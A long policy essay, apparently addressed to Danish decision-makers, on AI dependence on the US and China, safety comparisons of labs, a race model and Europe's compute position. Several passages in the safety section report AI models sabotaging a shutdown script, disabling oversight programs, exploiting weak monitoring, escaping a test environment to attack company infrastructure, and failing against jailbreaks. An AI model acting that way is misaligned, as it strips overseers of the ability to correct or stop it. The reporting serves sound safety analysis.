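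Germany waited to restrict Huawei, which had supplied more than half of the country's 5G radio equipment by 2022, according to the Danish consultancy Strand Consult. In July 2024 German mobile operators agreed to remove Chinese components from the core of their networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the software that manages the antennas by the end of 2029. The EU had recommended limits on risky suppliers in 2020, but by mid-2023 only ten member states had used them. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making the limits binding and giving mobile operators three years to comply.

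Forecasts of the cost depended on who made them. In 2019 a telecoms industry group that counted Huawei among its members estimated that a European ban on Chinese equipment would cost €55 billion and cause an 18-month delay. Strand Consult, a frequent critic of Huawei, estimated that replacing the equipment already installed would cost about $3.5 billion. The British and German experience suggests that a government saves most by deciding before its operators buy. Europeans could also buy from Ericsson and Nokia. A hospital can change AI models much faster than an operator can replace thousands of antennas, but no European supplier is as close to the AI frontier as Ericsson was to Huawei.

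### An audit of one hospital system

Suppose the public hospitals of eastern Denmark want AI to draft clinical notes for 10,000 doctors and nurses. They could rent an American closed model, run a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines, or run an open-weight model from a European company such as Mistral. The time savings in the last row are assumed.

| | American closed model | Chinese open-weight model | European open-weight model |
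|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop it tonight | Washington or the company | Nobody abroad | Nobody abroad |
| Who abroad could read patients' records | American authorities with a legal order | Nobody, if the machines stay offline | Nobody, if the machines stay offline |
| What the hospitals could lose later | Any version that the company retires | New versions | New versions, if the company fails or changes owner |
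| What to test before buying | Whether a fallback works | Hidden instructions, and any code it writes | Quality of notes in Danish |
| Time saved per person per day | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | 24 minutes |

The American model saves 5,000 hours a day. Suppose Washington cuts it off and the hospitals have prepared nothing. If they need 60 working days to choose, install and test a replacement, they lose

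60 × 5,000 = 300,000 hours

Now suppose they already have the Chinese model installed and tested as a fallback. They need two days to switch, and for the other 58 days they lose only the difference between the two models, 500 hours a day:

2 × 5,000 + 58 × 500 = 39,000 hours

If the chance of such a cut-off is 10 percent a year, the fallback saves an average of 26,100 hours a year. At €60 an hour, that makes it worth up to about €1.6 million a year. The fallback also weakens any American threat to cut off these hospitals, because a cut-off would do only about an eighth of the damage it would do without the fallback.

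Using the Chinese model all the time would be safer still, but the hospitals would give up 500 hours a day, or 110,000 hours over a year of 220 working days. That is more than the 30,000 hours a year they could expect to lose with the American model and no fallback. The Chinese model would save more time on average only if the chance of a cut-off exceeded about 37 percent a year. With the European model, the hospitals would give up 220,000 hours. On these numbers, they should rent the American model and keep an open-weight one ready. This result depends heavily on the assumed gap in quality. If the Chinese or European model were as good as the American one at writing Danish notes, there would be little reason to accept the risk of a cut-off.

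A repeat of June 2026 would be milder than this example, because it would last about 12 working days and the hospitals could probably fall back on an older model from the same company. A deliberate cut-off during a dispute over Greenland could be worse, because Washington might stop all the American models at once and the hospitals would have other emergencies to deal with.

Counting hours also works badly for a model that looks for tumors in scans, because an interruption delays diagnoses. EU law treats such software as a medical device, so a replacement may need a new assessment that takes far longer than 60 days. For that job, the hospitals would do better with a model they hold themselves, even a slightly weaker one, because they can keep the approved version for as long as they like.

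None of these choices would free the hospitals from American suppliers. All three models would probably run on Nvidia chips, and eastern Denmark's hospitals already keep their patient records in software from Epic, a Wisconsin company. The audit should start with the records software, because doctors can go back to writing their own notes but can't safely treat patients without being able to look up their allergies.

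## Judge whose lead carries less risk of accident and war

Danish hospitals can prepare for Washington cutting off a model, but not for the leading company losing control of one. That model would pursue whatever aims its training had left it with, and those aims might have nothing to do with the values of the country that built it.

Suppose a Dane gives 70 points out of 100 to a future under American leadership, 30 to one under Chinese leadership and none to one in which nobody controls the AI. If loss of control is very unlikely whoever leads, the American future is worth about 40 points more. If the chance is 50 percent whoever leads, the gap is 20 points. If the chance is 60 percent under an American leader and only 5 percent under a Chinese one, the two futures are worth 28 and 28.5 points, and the Dane has no reason to prefer the Americans. These numbers are invented, but they show why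 a minister has to ask which country's companies are more careful, and whether they could stay careful in a race.

### What testers find in the models

The most quoted comparison is a September 2025 study of DeepSeek by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests and the American reference models with 8 percent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

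The Commerce Department's interest in promoting American AI can't easily explain a gap that large. But a jailbreak test measures whether a user can persuade a model to help with a crime. It provides little evidence about whether the model would act against its own makers, except that a company that neglects jailbreaks has probably not done much about that risk either.

Newer tests show Chinese models improving unevenly. British and American government testers jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack networks. Kimi K3 was also much less capable than the best American models, which the testers ran with their safeguards switched off. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17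 on average and the American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack once in ten attempts. By late October, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, was reporting new curbs on Kimi's use for cyber offense.

Another result from October bears more directly on loss of control. A Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions. But AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model could still turn off the program meant to stop it, exploit weak monitoring, and be misled by deceptive instructions during a long task. American models have done similar things. In May 2025 the American group Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

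Concordia AI also runs a platform that scores models from both countries for risk. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports steadily low risk scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models in every area, including loss of control. The cyber offense risk of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models spiked and then fell, while the loss-of-control risk of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, rose. Concordia AI is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI and Anthropic, so its scores are better evidence for the American side than anything from the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it added that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

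### What the companies disclose

Chinese companies publish much less about their testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Many of these models must be small ones that could do little harm, and companies may test without publishing. But Anthropic counted companies instead of models and found a similar pattern for 2025. Only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

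*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports no known case of a third party testing a Chinese system before its release, while American companies allow some such tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found safety frameworks, which are companies' written rules for handling dangerous abilities, for half of the 30 AI agents it studied but for only one of the five Chinese ones. It notes that the Chinese companies may have rules they don't publish. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, though other countries' companies also have a patchy record.

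The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to early June. The institute has little reason to favor either country, because its co-founder Max Tegmark thinks nobody can win the race safely. In the table, "existential safety" means a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Existential safety |
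|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

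The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. Some of that gap reflects differences in openness, because the graders relied on public documents and a questionnaire answered by four of the five American companies and one of the three Chinese ones.

The grades are also slightly out of date. DeepSeek had no published safety framework in June, but around the start of December it published a policy for assessing its most powerful models, with stricter requirements for releasing them. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports this and a disclosure that few people would have expected from a Chinese company a year earlier. MiniMax said that in tests its new model M4 had broken out of its test environment and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened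 its defenses and kept some of M4's abilities out of the public version.

### American failures

The leading American companies, by contrast, have retreated from the promise that matters most here, which was to pause if a model came close to a dangerous limit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each made this pledge in some form, and the Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or dropped it. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything to replace it.

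American products have also done harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives who later killed themselves. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI apologized. During the war with Iran, an American strike reportedly killed around 120 children. When reporters pressed Dario Amodei on whether Anthropic's AI had played a part, he said he did not know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A developer that cannot find out what its system did in a war has lost some control over it, even if the system did what its users asked.

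On this evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more careful than any Chinese company, though their grades are poor. Not every American company has this advantage. If xAI built the decisive system, the United States would lead through a company with a worse safety grade than Alibaba.

### Would the Communist Party brake sooner?

In June 2026 some people who feared runaway AI were considering whether a Chinese lead might be safer. They reasoned that the Communist Party cares above all about staying in power, and that an AI nobody controlled would threaten that power more than any dissident could, so the party might stop one sooner than Washington would. This argument is stronger the more self-interested the party is, but it covers only the danger of runaway AI.

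Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego who studies the Chinese leadership, expects the Communist Party to place people who can "put their foot on the brake" in every agency and company that uses advanced AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, he said he was "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this. He also cited a speech at Davos in which the vice premier responsible for technology said that China could not go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes were.

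Chinese officials have also begun to write about the danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's AI safety governance framework contained much more on catastrophic risks than the first, and in September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had warned of loss of control. Beijing has sometimes put other goals ahead of speed, as when it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed them. But that is limited evidence of caution, because China was protecting the domestic chipmakers it needs to compete later.

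When Patel asked what would make someone shut down an AI, Shih gave the example of one that spread material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors could remove it. People who watch for subversive content might miss an AI that produced none but was secretly copying itself onto other computers. China's guidelines for AI emergencies grade incidents by severity but do not explicitly address the risks of frontier models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority on the grounds that the danger is not near. No one at DeepSeek's headquarters could shut down the copies of its open-weight models that other people have downloaded.

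The people able to slow AI development would also need to report the dangers they saw. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for warning colleagues about a virus. By Shih's account, Xi spends much of the year in policy meetings and hears from real experts, but interest groups also bring in experts who suit them. He also says that Xi now makes most decisions in committees where nearly everyone else is too junior to argue with him.

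Shih thinks China's leaders often make their worst decisions knowingly, because the party will accept deaths and slower growth to avoid losing control over an institution it uses to govern. During the pandemic, experts told the leadership that the American mRNA vaccines were better, and the government believed them but approved only Chinese ones to help its own drug companies. This seriously weakens the claim that China would brake sooner. The party would quickly stop an AI that threatened its power, but the same motive would give it a reason to leave a dangerous AI on if that AI was helping it to run the police or catch up with the United States.

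A safety system can also fail because someone hid a defect in it. On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor's power surged. Tests at another Soviet plant three years earlier had shown that lowering the control rods could briefly increase the power of this type of reactor. Its designers had not fixed the fault, and the operators did not know about it. Other countries learned of the accident two days later, when a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

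### Rice's argument for open societies

Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state from 2005 to 2009, argues that it is safer for an open society to lead because open societies correct their mistakes. Journalists, courts, opposition parties and unhappy employees can make a mistake public, and a government that ignores it can lose an election.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a fair test of China and the United States because both had to deal with the same faulty plane. One crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia, and the two accidents killed 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the Ethiopian crash, and the United States did so two days later. China probably found the decision easier because the manufacturer was American. But the United States did more to explain what went wrong. Congress investigated and publicly described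 how Boeing and the American regulator had missed the fault.

American AI companies disclose things that embarrass them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report saying it had built a model more capable than Mythos 5 and had new concerns about alignment, meaning whether its models pursue the aims their makers intend (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). In China, a state-linked institute found high risks in its tests of Chinese models but withheld most of the companies' names, so customers and rivals can't press those companies to fix the faults (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

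The American government has been less open than the companies. In August 2026 it completed a framework for testing frontier models before release but decided not to publish the details, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Americans will find it hard to correct mistakes in rules they have not seen. The government has, however, shown that it can intervene, as it did in June 2026 with an order against Anthropic's models. That order had nothing to do with loss of control, but it makes it harder to claim that only Beijing would step in.

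A more basic limit of Rice's argument is that open societies usually correct a mistake after someone has suffered from it. Boeing could fix its plane after two crashes, but a country might not get a second chance if an AI escaped human control. Openness would then help only if it exposed the smaller failures that came first.

The Chinese Communist Party would probably act faster on a danger it recognized, but the American system is better at finding dangers and making them known. I give more weight to finding them, because an AI's deception of its makers would be hard to notice.

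That advantage is modest for now. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the officials with authority over AI in both countries lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models.

### A model of the race

How careful a company can afford to be also depends on who is chasing it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities matter:

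- Capability is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety effort, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the winner's AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.
- Enmity, e, is how bad each team finds a rival's victory. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

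Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect

s × (1 − e)

because the leader's AI works with probability s. To overtake, the second team must make up the gap by cutting its own safety effort to just below s − Δ. It values its own success at 1, so it can then expect about

s − Δ

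It stays behind as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second:

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

To put this in months, suppose that dropping every precaution would save a team ten months. A two-month lead is then 0.2 and a six-month lead is 0.6. With enmity at 0.8, the leader's safety effort is

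two-month lead: 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, a 75 percent chance of disaster

six-month lead: 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, a 25 percent chance of disaster

Real leads are roughly this size. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The percentages are only illustrations, however, because nobody knows how many months full precautions would take.

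### How enmity adds danger

The same formula gives the chance of disaster at other levels of enmity.

| Enmity | Two-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 40% |

A strong preference about who wins can therefore be dangerous in itself. If both sides believe that the other's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, each will take almost any risk to prevent it, and even a lead that would otherwise have allowed complete safety no longer does. A Danish government that joined a campaign describing the race as a fight for survival might add a little to the hostility, though Denmark's private opinion has no effect.

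Export controls lengthen the American lead, which makes the leader safer in the model, but they may also increase enmity by convincing Chinese leaders that the United States means to hold China back. If controls doubled the lead from two months to four and also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster in the model would still be 50 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in their derivation the second team's enmity limits how careful the leader can be. A leading American team has to worry about how much the Chinese would hate to lose, and a leading Chinese team about how much the Americans would. Many American officials and company heads describe a Chinese victory as a catastrophe. Shih says that Xi badly wants to win, but there is little evidence that Beijing is sprinting for AGI. If that is right, the Americans would chase a Chinese leader more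 recklessly than the Chinese are now chasing an American one. This is a reason to prefer an American lead even if American values are no better.

A bigger difficulty is that the teams in the model correspond to companies, and the second-best company is usually American too. Anthropic could be eight months ahead of DeepSeek but only two months ahead of OpenAI, and the two-month lead would determine how careful it could be. The weakened pledges fit this pattern. A national lead makes AI safer only if the American companies stop racing one another, either because their government makes them or because they trust each other more than they trust Beijing.

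Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead would be safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he answers Anthropic's claim that a close race would push companies to release models too early and make governments reluctant to regulate by quoting Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger. But that finding is about the number of teams, and in their model a larger lead is clearly safer when capabilities are public. Ding argues more convincingly in the same passage that tighter chip controls make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, including on ways to use the chips themselves to check what an AI developer is doing.

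### What another team does

With public capabilities, adding a team always increases the danger in the model, because the best two teams are then likely to be closer together. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. The average gap between the best two is 0.6 divided by one more than the number of teams:

two teams: 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.20, a 75 percent chance of disaster

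three teams: 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15, an 81 percent chance of disaster

A European company that reached the frontier would count as such a team.

An additional team can instead reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, since strong ones expect to win anyway. If capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning, an additional team makes a weak one less likely to win. That case fits today's race poorly, because companies publish their test scores and rivals can try each other's models within hours of release.

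Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. This partly conflicts with Rice's argument, because the openness that exposes mistakes can also show a rival how close the race is. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing their safety failures in detail and saying less about how capable their next models will be.

### Would a large lead or a close race make war more likely?

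In the race model, a larger lead is never worse, but the model leaves out war. A country that is falling behind can cut corners on safety, but it can also attack the leader.

Anthropic calls a neck-and-neck race "destabilizing", with good reason. Governments often go to war because they disagree about who would win, and a clear lead leaves less room for disagreement. In a close race, either side might think it had a brief advantage and should use it. Each would also be tempted to deploy untested weapons because the other might do so first. An autonomous drone that misread a Chinese patrol near Taiwan could then start a fight that neither government wanted.

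A large lead creates a different danger, because the weaker side may decide to fight before its position gets worse. In 1914 German generals argued for war partly because they expected Russia's rearmament to make it too strong within about three years. In 1962 the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba partly to offset a large American lead in long-range missiles, and the crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, so blockading the island would be an obvious way for China to slow American progress if the United States were ahead. The leading country might also be more willing to use force if it expected to win easily.

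Suppose the Communist Party cared only about staying in power and thought it had a 60 percent chance of doing so through a war over Taiwan. It would attack only if it thought waiting gave it a smaller chance. An American lead in AI would make waiting that dangerous if the party expected Washington to use the lead to overthrow it, but the lead alone would not.

Shih's reading of Xi is mildly reassuring. He argues that if Xi wanted Taiwan badly enough to take a very risky gamble, he would have attacked already in his 12 years in power. Shih thinks Xi would attack if he were confident enough of success, but that events can change how much confidence he needs. Russia's failure to conquer Ukraine quickly probably raised that threshold by showing Xi that an autocrat can get bad intelligence about a war. A large Chinese lead in AI could lower it again if Xi's advisers told him that this time the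 outcome was certain.

How much this matters depends on how quickly armies can use better AI. Anthropic says a government could field a new military ability within weeks. Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He is probably right about most of what an army does. Hacking is the exception, because a model that finds software flaws can be used the day it is ready, with no new equipment and little training. A lead of several months could therefore matter in a crisis even if the rest of the army had barely changed.

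Nuclear weapons make a deliberate attack on the United States or China extremely dangerous, whoever leads in AI. China has about 600 warheads, far fewer than the United States, but a few that survived an attack could destroy American cities. That deterrent would weaken if AI could track China's mobile launchers and submarines or break into the systems that command them. A Chinese government that feared this might put its missiles on higher alert, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

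A large Chinese lead looks more likely to end in war than an American lead of the same size. China claims Taiwan and trains to take it, so a Chinese government that became confident of winning would already have a war in mind. The United States claims no Chinese territory, and the main danger of its lead is that China would attack out of fear. Washington can reduce that fear by leaving China's nuclear deterrent alone and not demanding political change in Beijing. Amodei's plan to offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's benefits in return for reform could backfire, because the Chinese Communist Party might well see reform as the loss of power it would fight to prevent.

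## Decide whether Europe could lead, and whether it should try

A large American or Chinese lead in AI would bring Denmark serious dangers, so a Danish minister might well prefer Europe to lead. Europe's institutions help us judge whether it would be a good leader, but its ability to lead depends on its chips and money.

### Why a Dane might prefer a European lead

Danes have a vote in Europe but none in the United States or China. They elect members of the European Parliament, and a Danish minister sits in the Council, where the governments of the 27 EU countries decide on laws. Denmark has about 1.3 percent of the EU's population, but even Germany, the largest member, has less than a fifth. Most Council decisions need the support of at least 15 countries with 65 percent of the population between them, and foreign policy decisions usually need all 27 to agree. Anyone who wanted to use a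 jointly controlled European AI against Denmark would first have to persuade many governments.

The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled against governments over surveillance. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls. In 2020 it struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans scoring people on their social behavior, though it exempts military and national security uses, where a government could do the most harm.

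The EU has not threatened any ally's territory. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) argues that a European-led set of AI technologies would give other countries an alternative to those of the US and China, one "aligned with democratic norms". Europe's good conduct matters more to Canada than to Denmark, because Canadians have no vote in the EU and would have to rely on it.

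That good conduct may partly reflect weakness. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal, and they withdrew after the United States put pressure on the British pound. Europe's shared institutions are therefore better evidence of how it would use power than its recent restraint. But European countries would not automatically share control of a leading model. Mistral, the best-known European maker of large language models, is a French company, and EU treaties leave national security to each country. If Mistral had the leading model, the French president could probably give it orders, much as Washington did with Anthropic, whatever Denmark thought. Denmark would get a real say only if the model belonged to a joint body like CERN, the physics laboratory that 25 countries run with one vote each.

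### Europe's own weaknesses

Hungary's score of 0.32 on V-Dem's index shows that EU membership does not keep a country democratic. The EU can at least withhold money from a government that weakens its courts, while no outside body can put that kind of pressure on Washington or Beijing. The EU froze billions of euros for Hungary in 2022, 12 years after Viktor Orbán returned to power. In December 2023 it released about €10 billion, one day before a summit at which other leaders needed Orbán's cooperation on Ukraine.

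European governments have also misused surveillance technology. Poland's previous government used Pegasus, Israeli software that takes over phones, against nearly 600 people between 2017 and 2022. One of them was running the opposition's election campaign. Poland was subject to EU data law and EU courts throughout.

The far right could soon govern France, which has Europe's most ambitious AI plans. National Rally won the most votes in the first round of the 2024 parliamentary election, and France elects a president in April 2027. A far-right victory need not end democracy. Giorgia Meloni has governed Italy since 2022, and Italians can still vote her out. But a Dane who prefers France to the United States because of Trump could see French voters elect a nationalist too.

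The checks that make Europe safer also make it slow. The EU took more than three years to turn the AI Act from a proposal into law, and ChatGPT came out during that time. The EU's strongest trade weapon, the anti-coercion instrument, allows about four months just to examine whether another country is using coercion, while Anthropic switched off its models within hours of a letter from Washington. *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* (Csernatoni and Ülgen, 2025) argues that national interests hold back a common technology policy. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* notes that many parts of the EU's new plan to reduce its technological dependence will take effect only after Trump has left office.

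Speeding up also carries a risk. Csernatoni (2025) warns in *The EU's AI Power Play* that the EU's recent turn towards deregulation could weaken democratic oversight, and that oversight is a large part of the reason for preferring Europe.

Defence is the other weakness. EU countries together spent €343 billion on defence in 2024, a little over a third of what the United States spent, and they rely on American satellites, refuelling aircraft and missile defences. A Europe with the best AI and a weak army would have to ask Washington to help protect technology that other countries badly wanted.

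A jointly controlled European lead would probably still be less dangerous for Denmark than an American or Chinese one, because many governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse it. A lead held by France alone would offer much less protection.

### How far behind Europe is

Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Dubach (2026), in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, puts the EU at 4.8 percent of the performance of known chip clusters, about a third of China's share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), which measures electrical power instead, projects that Europe's AI data centers will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. But because other regions are building too, Europe's share would rise to 8 percent in 2028 and then fall back to just over 5 percent.

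Even 21 gigawatts is uncertain. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) counts 101 known projects, but the ten largest make up more than half of the planned capacity, so the forecast fails if a few investors change their minds. The biggest planned sites are in France and Portugal, at a gigawatt or more each. Garicano and Grimm, in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* (2026), expect the one at Sines, on the Portuguese coast, to become Europe's largest data center soon.

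European laboratories are further behind than the compute figures suggest. *The AI race* (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, 2026) gives totals of 40 foundation models for the United States, 15 for China and three for Europe. These totals match Stanford University's count of notable models for 2024 alone. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, €1.3 billion of it from ASML. By comparison, Bradford expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026 (*Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, 2026).

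Successful European AI companies may also not stay European. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. More recently, according to Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, Nvidia bought the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the German translation company DeepL partnered with Amazon's cloud business. They argue that even when European AI companies do well, most of the value flows to the American companies that supply their models and computing.

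At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the EU announced a €200 billion investment program for AI, but Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* describes much of it as repackaged money. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a law to triple the EU's data center capacity, which it estimated would take another €200 billion by 2036, mostly from private investors. Daan Juijn, an AI researcher interviewed in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, says American cloud companies spend that much in a single quarter.

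The 2025 program includes €20 billion for AI gigafactories, a handful of sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Epoch AI's figures suggest that each of Nvidia's 2026 chips equals about 3.9 H100s on average, so one gigafactory would have the computing power of some 390,000 H100s, a third of what Colossus 2 in Tennessee already has. Companies, universities and public bodies would share the European sites, so nobody could use a whole site for a long training run.

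Europe might instead attract an existing laboratory. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, describes Austria's hope of luring leading AI companies to the EU, where the law is more predictable than an American president's decisions. That predictability is attractive after June 2026, but a company that moved to Vienna would still need American chips, and Washington could use export controls to stop it from taking its models along.

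### What one frontier site would cost

No official price list exists for a training site at the frontier, but two rough calculations give similar answers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the world's investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centers at the start of 2026, and Europe 2031 estimates that the total is now growing 2.2-fold a year:

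30 × 2.2 − 30 = 36 gigawatts added in a year

$1,000 billion ÷ 36 = about $28 billion per gigawatt

Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia cost about $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts:

$6.4 billion ÷ 0.17 = about $38 billion per gigawatt

At $1.15 to the euro, that is a range of €24 billion to €33 billion. Suppose then that a one-gigawatt site costs €30 billion.

| | Approximate size | What a €30 billion site would take |
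|---|---|---|
| EU economy, per year | €18 trillion | 0.2% |
| German federal budget, 2026 | €525 billion | 6% |
| EU budget, 2026 | €193 billion | 16% |
| All Danish public spending, per year | €190 billion | 16% |
| EU gigafactory fund | €20 billion | 150% |

The EU could therefore afford a site. Germany could build one alone if it were willing to cut other spending or borrow, but Denmark could not reasonably do so.

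The price of electricity is a smaller problem for Europe than the wait for a grid connection. A one-gigawatt data center running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, which costs about €880 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If American power cost half as much, the European site would pay an extra €440 million a year. That is about 7 percent of the roughly €6 billion in value that its chips and buildings would lose each year if they lasted five years. Connecting to the grid can take seven to ten years in Europe's busiest data center regions.

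The main difficulty is that one site is not enough to keep a country at the frontier. The four American companies' $700 billion would pay for about 20 such sites in 2026 alone. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from the University of Oxford, makes the best case that Europe could still catch up. It argues that Europe and other mid-sized economies could probably build competitive frontier models within a few years if they pooled their compute and brought together the many leading researchers who have ties to them. But it concedes that they would probably need to invest significantly more to keep up afterwards. If Europe spent €30 billion to come close in 2028, it could be a year behind again in 2029.

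A European lead is therefore not a realistic choice for now. The Commission seems to accept this. According to Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the coming end of European digital sovereignty*, the Commission acknowledges in its July 2026 plan on cybersecurity and AI that companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside the EU.

### What ASML can and cannot do for Europe

Europe does make one thing that every frontier AI company needs: the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each machine produces its light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin with a laser every second. Ordinary lenses would absorb this light, so mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct it onto the chip.

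In the May 2026 Carnegie Europe podcast *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?*, Barkin says that China has spent billions on its own chip industry without finding a substitute for ASML. In *AI*, Szczepanski (2026) includes ASML, but not Mistral, among the few assets that give Europe bargaining power.

But Europe does not have sole control over ASML. ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. Dubach points out that the American technology in the machines lets Washington restrict their sale under its rules on foreign-made products. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it. IMD's *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026) cites this as proof that Europe doesn't set the limits on its own technology. Within Europe, the Dutch government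 grants the export licenses, so Denmark and Germany could only ask it to use them on Europe's behalf.

Retaliating through ASML would also be slow. If Washington cut off European AI users and the Netherlands responded by stopping deliveries of new machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they had, at least until they needed ASML's engineers or spare parts. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea would suffer first, although both countries are democracies that had done nothing to Europe. American AI companies would notice months later, when fewer new chips arrived, whereas European hospitals would have noticed the American cut-off on the first day. ASML could therefore help to deter a permanent cut-off, but it would be little use against a short one like that of June 2026.

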